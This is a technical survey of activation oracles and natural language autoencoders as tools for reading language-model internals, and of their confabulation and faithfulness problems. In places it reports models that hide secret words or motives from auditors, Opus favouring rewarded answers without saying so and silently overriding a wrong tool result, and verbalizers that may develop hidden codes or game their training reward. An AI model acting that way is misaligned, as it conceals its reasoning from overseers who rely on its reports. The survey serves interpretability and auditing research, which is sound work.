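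The biographies came in three versions. In the first, the attributes fitted the stereotypes that go with each name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, both the names and the attributes were fantasy words. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama 3.

| Biographies | Input text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
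|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained verbalizer seems to have answered mostly from the names. When asked for a person's country, it scored 0.72 when the attributes fitted the names and 0.03 when they didn't. Even when it was given activations from the subject model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones. Most of Patchscopes' 0.12 comes from sports and board games, where there are so few likely answers that many attempts can easily include the right one.

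Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizers on fantasy biographies as well, using more people and at most ten possible values for each attribute.

| Who had learned the fantasy facts | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and verbalizer | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The second row shows the most damaging result. The subject model had learned nothing about these people, so its activations could supply their names but not their attributes, yet the verbalizers did as well as before. Li and colleagues conclude that such a verbalizer is "too expressive" and fabricates answers from its own knowledge.

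They argue that a faithful verbalizer would have scored 0. That standard is a little strict, because with ten or fewer possible values, guessing gets at least one answer in ten right. But the verbalizer could only have learned those values from its own training.

Excess expressiveness may not explain all the low scores, though. When both models had learned the facts, a linear probe, which has no world knowledge, averaged only 0.25 on the subject's activations, so those activations may have contained little information about the facts. A model can store a fact in its weights without the fact appearing in its activations when the model processes a name.

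Karvonen and colleagues found some support for this when they built their own version of the shuffled test. Their fine-tuned subject models answered open questions about the people with over 80% accuracy but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions, so the knowledge was fragile. The oracles for the open-weight models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained verbalizers. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly, but its training data made no clear difference.

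### Identical words, different activations

Predicting nearby words makes up more than half of an activation oracle's training, so oracles are probably good at recovering text. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, designed a test where that skill wouldn't help. They gave a reasoning model either a complete maths problem or one with a necessary fact missing, and found 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in its reasoning in either case. The oracle received only the activations from these fragments.

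It gave the same classification for the complete and incomplete problems in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

Jakkli and colleagues also questioned oracles without giving them activations, on topics that Chinese models are trained to censor, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. The oracle's answers sometimes included more censored information without activations than with them. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of the censored model, so it already contained the facts, and the fine-tuning had apparently weakened the censorship. In the conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, they recommend running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

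In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that some of these tests underestimate oracles. When asked whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But when one true and one false case were picked at random, it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the true case 83% of the time.

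This can't fully explain the earlier results, because Jakkli and colleagues used the same measure on their own version of the task and got only 60%, where chance is 50%. The two groups used different tasks, and a more sensitive score doesn't show whether the oracle is reading the nearby text.

Bauer and colleagues also found that the original oracle gave better answers when it had more activations. When they asked it why a model was about to abandon its current line of reasoning, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with fifty. The subject model scored lower than 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text.

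To improve the oracles, they wrote new training questions about what a model would go on to think, choosing ones that were hard to answer from the preceding text. The new oracles were less vague and did better on a test that uses identical words from different contexts, but they still hallucinated frequently.

### Oracles that miss what is there

An oracle can also leave out information the activations contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies gave hints and others refused to discuss the secret. They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations, using the same questions each time.

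Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles trained on a suspicious model read it less well than oracles trained elsewhere, contrary to what an auditor might expect. The table shows how often each kind of oracle recovered the secret from the copies that gave hints and were fine-tuned without ordinary conversations.

| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Word or a close clue |
|---|---|---|
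| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The highest scores may partly reflect the hints, since an oracle that recovers the text of a good hint can guess the word. But all three kinds of oracle received the same activations, so the hints don't explain why the last kind did so badly. Every oracle did worse on copies that refused, and the differences between them were smaller.

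The problem was specific to the word. When a copy kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret, the oracle trained on a "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle trained on a "moon" copy did the reverse.

The information still reached the oracle, since a linear probe on the oracle's later activations identified the secret word far more often than chance. Bersia and Gaintseva then undid the oracle's fine-tuning a few layers at a time. Undoing it in layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability the most, so these layers seem to help keep the word out of the answer.

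A plausible explanation is that training taught the oracle to ignore the secret, because the secret left a trace in nearly every training activation but was almost never the answer to a training question. Bersia and Gaintseva studied only artificial secrets in one base model, so it isn't clear how common such blind spots are. Still, an oracle's failure to mention a hidden goal is weak evidence that the goal is absent, especially if researchers trained the oracle on the model they suspect.

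### How the question affects the answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built question-answering oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 by fine-tuning verbalizers from natural language autoencoders on the LatentQA data. Simply rewording the questions raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about 10%. For example, one test could ask "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or ask whether the assistant had answered out of ethical concern.

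The oracles also invented reasons. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one gave the unrelated explanation that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found these inventions harder to recognise than those in unprompted descriptions, because the question helps an oracle produce a plausible answer. For example, if a researcher asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle can guess from the question alone.

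*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) replaces the question with one fixed instruction. Its verbalizer receives this instruction and the activation, then writes out whatever information it can recover. This removes any hints a question might contain, but the verbalizer can still draw on its own knowledge.

### What the input text can't explain

The tests with secret words are the best evidence that verbalizers do read activations. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the 20 copies of Gemma were asked for their secret word with the same prompts. An oracle that ignored the activations could not tell the copies apart, so it could be right only about 5% of the time, by naming one of the 20 words every time. The actual oracle was right 21% of the time. The input text and the oracle's own knowledge were the same for every copy, so they cannot explain the difference.

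*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for verbalizers that receive no question. Three copies of a model, each with a different secret word, processed identical text, and the same verbalizer gave three different answers. In Bersia and Gaintseva's study, the oracle trained on the original model often recovered the secret from the copies that normally gave hints, even when those copies were producing uninformative text.

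Jakkli and colleagues also got a positive result when they added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to a model's activations. The model's text hardly changed, but the oracle detected the intervention, while a language model that read only the text did not.

In all of these cases, researchers had altered the subject's weights or activations, so the text no longer determined what the subject held. The case for oracles is weaker when the subject is unaltered. Bauer and colleagues trained a model to answer the same questions from the preceding text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as an oracle, though they don't consider this strong evidence. The model was a copy of the subject, so it could compute the same activations itself. They conclude that if the result held up, oracles would still be useful for auditing a model that differs from the oracle's starting point, but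 would be no better than reading the text for monitoring a model that is the same as that starting point.

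## Explanations trained to reconstruct the activation

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead trains its verbalizer on how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* describes a closely related method that was developed independently.

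The reconstructor checks every explanation automatically, but it does not escape the regress. It is another opaque language model, and it is trained alongside the verbalizer it is supposed to check.

### From summaries to reconstructions

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the subject model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear map converts its last activation into a reconstruction of the original activation.

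When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained directly from these copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received a late-layer activation in place of a word. They therefore gave both halves a warm start, for which they cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write Claude's list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. After the warm start, the FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4. Claude was given the text but not the activation, so its lists were guesses about what a model might be representing. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

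The main training uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely. The reward is higher when the reconstructor's squared error is smaller. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to reduce that error. If guessing the average activation gives a squared error of 0.5 and reconstructing it from the descriptions gives 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. This stage raises the FVE to its final 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

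### Why a false description can score well

The text affects the reward only through the reconstructor's output. Suppose a subject has just two activations, one for texts about cats and one for texts about dogs. The verbalizer could write "this text is about dogs" for every cat text and "this text is about cats" for every dog text. The reconstructor would learn to map each description to the correct activation, so FVE would be 1 even though every description was false. The reward doesn't require words to keep their ordinary meanings, though this probably makes training easier for a real reconstructor, which starts out as a language model.

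The reward also does not require readable text. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while FVE went up. The warm start and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model help to prevent this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think that enough training would probably lead to *steganography*, meaning text that carries information hidden from an ordinary reader.

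To look for such a code, they rewrote explanations and measured how much FVE fell. If the verbalizer had hidden information in its choice of words or the order of its points, rewriting should have destroyed that information. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its bullet points and translating it into French each caused only a small drop, and the drops didn't grow during training.

An outside test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, supports this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* predicted that the two halves would have developed a private code, but found little sign of one. When a model that had not trained with the pair reworded an explanation, the reconstruction moved by a median of 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from a different activation's explanation. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. However, about one rewrite in twenty moved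 it by more than 25%, and nothing in the text showed which ones would. The rewriting model also came from the same family as the verbalizer, so the two may use language in similar ways.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) concludes that models pass the reconstruction test by conveying the gist and by using private codes, and that training aimed at the test leads to collapse or gaming instead of faithful explanations.

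Passing these tests rules out only codes that depend on wording. The swap of cats and dogs would go undetected, because a French translation of "this text is about dogs" is still about dogs. Another rewrite, which made the explanations coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other, did lower FVE substantially. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this removes information, so the drop doesn't prove steganography. But at least one of two contradictory claims must be false, so the reconstructor may well have been getting information from false claims.

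### Steering with an edited explanation

The best-known experiment supporting the method uses a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor (AR), took the difference

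$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

and added it to Opus's own activation $h$ at the line break:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. At 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in a cat's house. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus, but it worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a different layer.

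In another experiment, a user asks Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus nearly always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation of one token in the formula, then steered Opus with the difference between the two reconstructions. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector of the same kind had less effect. This is a better test than the rhyme because the edit changes how the explanation describes the reward instead of inserting the word the model should output. However, the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

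Both results show that the reconstructor can turn English into activations that the subject responds to. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer described the original activation correctly. The reconstructor began as the subject's early layers, so a sentence about a mouse would probably produce a mouse-like activation whoever wrote it. A person who knew only the first line of the couplet might guess "rabbit" too. A useful control would be to make the same edits to an explanation that a language model had invented without access to the activation, and compare the steering effects.

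### What other methods confirm

Some explanations led to facts that researchers could check elsewhere. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the model replied, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Across five conversations, each with a different language, references to the language Opus eventually used appeared early, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data.

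In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before it called the tool. Attribution graphs also showed features for a number ending in 91 before the call. In Anthropic's auditing test, NLAs helped an investigating agent find a model's hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, up from less than 3%.

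These cases are good reasons to use an NLA as a source of hypotheses. The Russian case is the most convincing, because the explanation could be checked against the training data, which neither half of the NLA had produced. But these are selected case studies, and researchers checked the explanations that seemed interesting.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested individual claims, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to split explanations into claims about the input text and judge whether each was true. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on the right theme did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. The reconstructor could therefore in principle be used to detect the verbalizer's false claims, but the differences were too noisy to judge single claims.

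The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text and found that repeated claims were more likely to be true. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For a text about Korean historical records, an explanation might correctly identify the dynasty but name a chronicle that the text never mentions. This is a *confabulation*, a specific claim that the subject's input doesn't support. Anthropic therefore advises people to read NLA explanations for their themes and to corroborate them by other means.

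The reconstructor is even less helpful when a false claim closely resembles a true one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compares each activation's explanation with explanations of other activations, and the correct explanation gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. But when a language model changed a single claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original explanation gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval is 47% to 73%, so this result may be no better than chance.

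The reconstructor was more sensitive to changes in wording than to false claims. Changing one token turned the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, when it was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Altering a claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

### The verbalizer as a black box

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede the main point of the regress argument. They call the verbalizer "fundamentally a black box" and say that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given statement. They worry most that the verbalizer could infer more than the activation encodes and describe structure that isn't there. Probes and sparse autoencoders have less capacity to do this.

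As a partial defence, they speculate that the verbalizer, which receives only one activation, has less material for making its own inferences than a model questioned about the whole conversation. Unlike an oracle, the verbalizer also receives no question that might suggest an answer.

This defence works better against leading questions than against the verbalizer's general knowledge. A language model can supply a plausible king from an activation that encodes only "Korean history". Anyone can check claims about the input against the text, but there is no such record for claims about what the subject model is planning or suspects, which are the claims people most want an NLA for.

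### Training on deliberate falsehoods

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* summarises work in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested how much it matters whether the warm-start summaries are true. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's released code. For one NLA, they told Claude to write summaries in which every statement was false but related to the text. For instance, a workshop on Latin American textile art became a tradition from Portuguese fishing villages.

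| Warm-start summaries | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if a Claude model judged it true of the input text, with partial credit for partly true claims. The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. This is close to the swap of cats and dogs, but in a real system. Reinforcement learning made the second NLA's claims slightly more plausible and the first NLA's claims much less plausible.

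Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. First, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up, and those words may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. When they trained an NLA only on the part of each summary about the final token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may have varied with the text in ways that the reconstructor could learn. For example, if the verbalizer always described a textile workshop as a fishing village, the reconstructor could learn to produce the activation for a textile workshop whenever a summary mentioned a fishing village.

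Their other experiments favour the method. They added Cato's line that Carthage must be destroyed to every warm-start summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. The share of explanations that mentioned the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

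An NLA is therefore unlikely to keep an opinion that Claude happened to include in every summary, because a sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information and takes up space in a short explanation. This reasoning doesn't rule out false details that change with the input, since those can be useful to the reconstructor.

Zhang and Turner used one small, rather old model, and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic did for the same model. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is also much more accurate than theirs. By their account, 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, as were 28% of those about named people and things and 24% of those about other details. Nobody has reported whether a false warm start would survive as well in a model the size of Opus 4.6.

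### Useful explanations that are mostly unsupported

An explanation can be informative without being true, so *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) scores the two properties separately. One copy of a language model sees only the explanation and answers questions about the source text or the subject model's behaviour. Another copy sees both the source text and the explanation, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It ignores predictions about upcoming text and claims about hidden computation because it can't check them.

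One study tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. From an explanation alone, one judge picked the real continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. But between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations were unsupported or contradicted.

One example shows how both can be true. In the source text, Jonn Hart is a stage name and the person's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveys that the text gives somebody's real name, but it offers three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

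The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was the worst of the four, at 92.6%. This makes the trademark test harder to interpret, because that test used a released NLA for the same model and assumed that the original explanations were true. If many of the original claims were already false, replacing one false claim with another gives no reason to expect better reconstruction from the original. The near-chance result could then be partly a fault in the test, but many of the claims in the explanations would still be false.

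Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs from scratch on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus, an open model with 8 billion weights. In all three, an index of explanation defects rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90.

The explanations became more informative over the same period. To measure this, the researchers paired similar sources that give opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Without an explanation, the judge did no better than chance. Their figures imply that with the right explanation, the judge's typical probability for the correct answer rose from 60–67% after the warm start to 68–82% later in training, while with the other source's explanation it fell from 22–32% to 8–20%. Much of the gain on their combined measure therefore comes from explanations becoming more misleading when paired with the wrong text. This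 shows that the explanations carry specific information, but it helps a reader who has the right explanation less directly.

### Flat in one study, rising in another

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They took this as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't directly encourage confabulation, but results from the retrained systems suggest that it does.

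Part of the disagreement comes from what the two groups measured. The index that Lek and colleagues used in their correlations averages the share of bad claims and the number of writing defects, and Anthropic's researchers also saw writing quality decline. But the definition of the index doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since the separate measures of confabulation also rose, by up to 11 percentage points.

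The warm start probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Lek and colleagues used summaries from a Qwen model, while Anthropic used summaries from Claude. But Zhang and Turner also used Claude's summaries and saw plausible claims fall by almost two thirds.

The size of the subject may matter more. Among the four released NLAs, those for the 27-billion and 70-billion-weight models had the lowest rates of bad claims, about 76% each, and the one for the 7-billion-weight model had the highest. Anthropic measured its flat rate on its own Claude models, which are presumably larger. A stronger verbalizer may be able to pass on more information without inventing details. The Opus NLA also had a lower FVE than the small ones, about 0.61, so it may not have trained far enough for its rate of bad claims to rise.

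The judges and texts differed too. Anthropic's judge made some mistakes, and random mistakes make a trend look smaller. If a judge gets one verdict in five wrong at random, a real rise of 10 points will look like a rise of 6. Some of Lek and colleagues' source texts are single sentences, which leave little for an explanation's claims to match. This may partly explain their high rates.

Evaluating saved versions of the Claude NLAs and the open ones with the same judge and texts would settle much of this. For now, the results for small open models look solid, and the flat rate may be specific to larger models. None of these studies found that ordinary NLA training made explanations more truthful, even though true claims help reconstruction more than false ones.

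### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. A description usually fits many possible activations, and the reconstructor has to answer with just one. NLAs rescale activations to length 1, so for an activation $H$ and a guess $u$ of that length,

$$\|H-u\|^2 = 2 - 2\,H\cdot u$$

If $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that the description fits, the average error is $2 - 2\,\mu\cdot u$. The best guess points in the same direction as $\mu$, which leaves an error of

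$$2 - 2\|\mu\|$$

This formula uses only the average, so two descriptions that fit very different sets of activations get the same reward if the averages are the same.

Suppose the activation is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. The description "horizontal" is informative because it rules out two of the four. But the average of the remaining two is still zero, so the error is 2 with or without the description.

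Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, which it must denoise using the description. In the example, suppose the true activation is $(1,0)$ and a moderate amount of noise turns it into $(0.55, 0.5)$. Without a description, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both plausible, so the best estimate lies between them, at about $(0.48, 0.41)$, with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out $(0,1)$, which moves the estimate to about $(0.91, 0)$ and reduces the error to about 0.01. Flow-NLA adds up the errors over many noise levels and rewards the verbalizer for making the total small.

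| Subject | Training | Questions about the source answered correctly | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
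| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The explanations stayed about as useful and became noticeably cleaner, but most of their claims were still bad. Flow-NLA mainly kept confabulation from rising above its level after the warm start.

The proof shows only that the ordinary reward ignores some information, not that it favours falsehoods. The new reward has no term for truth either. A verbalizer that swapped "horizontal" and "vertical" would do just as well under Flow-NLA once the reconstructor had learned the swap. Lek and colleagues accept that their method doesn't guarantee that the explanations' claims are supported, and that other differences between the runs limit how much of the improvement they can credit to the reward.

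### Rewarding a match with the text

A more direct remedy is to reward the verbalizer for being right about the input text. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, the verbalizer is trained to rebuild that text from one activation. Its reward depends on whether another model can answer questions about the input from the rebuilt text, and on how many names and numbers match. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this training raised the average score on these questions from 0.46 to 0.61, while the best competing method scored 0.49. It also made the rebuilt text more repetitive. The share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from under 1% to 28%.

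This reward penalises invented names, but it also changes the purpose of the tool. A researcher usually has the input text already and wants to know what the model is doing with it. Lek and colleagues therefore decided against supervision from the source, which would steer explanations away from information that only the activation holds. In the Russian case, the prompt was entirely in English, so training a verbalizer only to match the prompt would not have rewarded it for mentioning Russian.

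*Train the Model, Not the Reader* instead trains the subject model so that a probe can read chosen content from its activations. The verbalizer's claims can then be checked against the probe. In an artificial test environment, this training raised the share of the chosen content that a probe-based auditor could cover from 37% to 100%. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the probe was more reliable than the verbalizer and ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones. The approach covers only content that developers choose in advance, so it can't check an explanation's claims about anything else.

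## How expressive an explainer should be

There are four main views on how much an explainer should be able to compute:

- as little as possible, which usually means a linear map
- as much as the subject's own later layers
- as much as the question needs, if researchers can check the answer some other way
- whatever gives the shortest total description, counting the tool, its explanations and the errors that remain

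### As simple as possible

A simple tool has little capacity to produce answers that don't come from the network it explains. More flexible probes were better at memorising random tags, and an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network.

Many neuroscientists prefer linear maps for a similar reason. In a typical experiment, they train a map from one layer of an image-recognition network to recordings from a region of the brain, then repeat this for other layers to see which predicts the recordings best. Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, point out that a powerful enough map could turn an early layer's numbers into a late layer's. Both layers would then predict the recordings equally well, so the comparison would be useless.

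The main objection to a linear tool is that it will miss whatever a network stores nonlinearly. How much this matters depends on how often networks store information that way.

### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use the circles for sums such as "two days from Monday".

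Two unrelated features together take up two dimensions, as a circle does, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for features that are really two-dimensional. They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could fail this test because they are independent, and dog breeds could fail it because a dog has only one breed.

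A linear probe can still pick out a single day when the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. To find Tuesday, the probe measures how far each point lies in Tuesday's direction. Tuesday scores 1, its neighbours about 0.62 and the other days less, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Tuesday from the rest. But no linear probe can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, because a straight line cuts a circle into only two arcs and those three days aren't consecutive.

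Researchers disagree about whether to call the circles linear. Sutter and colleagues cite them as evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. Engels and colleagues call them linear in the sense that each lies in a flat plane. Geiger and colleagues agree, so they could still say that they knew of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

Whether a representation looks non-linear can also depend on which property researchers probe for. They initially concluded that a small GPT trained on moves in the board game Othello stored the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues later read the board with linear probes by testing whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. A disc's colour depends on comparing two bits, whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player is, so it has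 the same structure as the stairwell light.

### How common curved features are

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call curved structures ubiquitous in language models. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in an age, a temperature, a colour or a day, and found that Llama 3.1 8B placed the values along smooth curves and surfaces. When they gradually moved an activation from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's output also changed smoothly. But they chose concepts that vary continuously, so their results don't measure what share of all concepts are curved.

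A model can use several dimensions to represent even a single number. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a language model decides where to break a line of text. The model counts the characters so far and stores the count along a rippling curve that many attention heads build together.

Linear probes can work well without revealing such shapes. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026), they were highly accurate on every task in three models. One direction captured more than 90% of the variation for the depth of nested brackets, but the best direction for the size of a number captured only 40% to 62%, and that representation needed four or five directions.

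*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a survey of how many directions features need. Dooms and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a small version of the language model Qwen 3.5 and let each feature combine several directions. Five directions were enough to capture most features well. Many features were essentially one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated ones. When they removed the limit on directions, most features spread across every dimension available, so the number of directions a feature appears to need depends partly on the tool.

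The newest evidence is more favourable to single directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained sparse autoencoders of increasing size on two large embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while a standard method that doesn't look for sparse features mostly found no features in common.

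This is good evidence that many directions are stable, which earlier work had put in doubt. It doesn't rule out curves, though, because a stable set of directions could cover a curve piece by piece. Bhalla and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders often break curves up this way.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a network can store and read linearly grows exponentially with its number of neurons, although non-linear reading could allow even more.

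Linear tools remain a reasonable default, but researchers who look at one direction at a time will misdescribe dates, ages, counts and probably much else that varies continuously. The lack of known non-linear variables is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools.

### As expressive as the subject's later layers

An activation can affect the subject's behaviour only through the layers that come after it. Information that those layers can't extract doesn't affect the output, so an explainer doesn't need to find it. But if the layers can compare two stored bits, a linear explainer may miss information that the subject uses.

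Neuroscientists make a similar argument when they treat a linear map as a stand-in for what the next brain area could read. Ivanova and colleagues have three objections:

- Some recordings cover the whole brain, and no single area reads all of that.
- Real neurons probably read from only a few others, and in non-linear ways.
- A linear map can also read too much. Each point in a brain scan blends the activity of many neurons, and small biases in the blend can show which way a line on a screen is tilted. A linear map can use those biases even though the neurons themselves rely on a different signal.

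The first objection doesn't apply to a transformer, where we know exactly which layers read an activation. But the limit this sets is often very loose. In Gemma-2-2B, an activation from layer 5 has 21 layers ahead of it, which together can do most of what the model can do. After the last layer, little remains except one weighted sum for each possible next word. So the rule would allow something close to a verbalizer for early layers but only a linear probe for the last one.

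A more serious problem is that the later layers may be capable of a computation they never perform. A probe with the same architecture as those layers, but separately trained weights, could compare two bits that the subject model ignores. Patchscopes avoids new weights by using the subject model's actual layers, but those layers can still add information of their own.

### As expressive as the question demands

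Ivanova and colleagues would choose the map to suit the research goal. A doctor who wants to know which patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's within a year can use any map that predicts well for new patients. Someone comparing two theories of how the brain represents faces needs a restricted map, because a powerful one could hide the difference between them.

This fits how researchers already use explainers. A verbalizer is sensible for generating leads, because somebody will check them. In the Russian case, the decisive evidence came from the training data, so it hardly mattered that the verbalizer was a black box. Someone who wants to know whether layer 10 stores a verb's tense has more reason to use a simple probe.

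The weakness of this approach is that outside checks can fail unnoticed. One popular check tests whether a language model can predict the explained model's behavior when given an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that the predicting model often relies on prior knowledge of the task. For film reviews, its predictions matched the correct label almost 100% of the time with every type of prompt, so the explanations could make hardly any difference. An existing test called ConSim addresses this problem by hiding the category names, so the predicting model has to use the explanation.

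For other questions, such as what a model is planning, there may be no check at all.

### The shortest total description

The fourth view avoids choosing a type of tool in advance. It extends Voita and Titov's description lengths from labels to whole activations. To send someone a set of activations, we can send a tool, then an explanation of each activation, then corrections for whatever the tool gets wrong. The best explainer minimises

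$$L(\text{tool}) + L(\text{explanations}) + L(\text{remaining errors})$$

This makes expressiveness acceptable as long as it pays for itself. A giant lookup table makes no errors, but sending the table is expensive.

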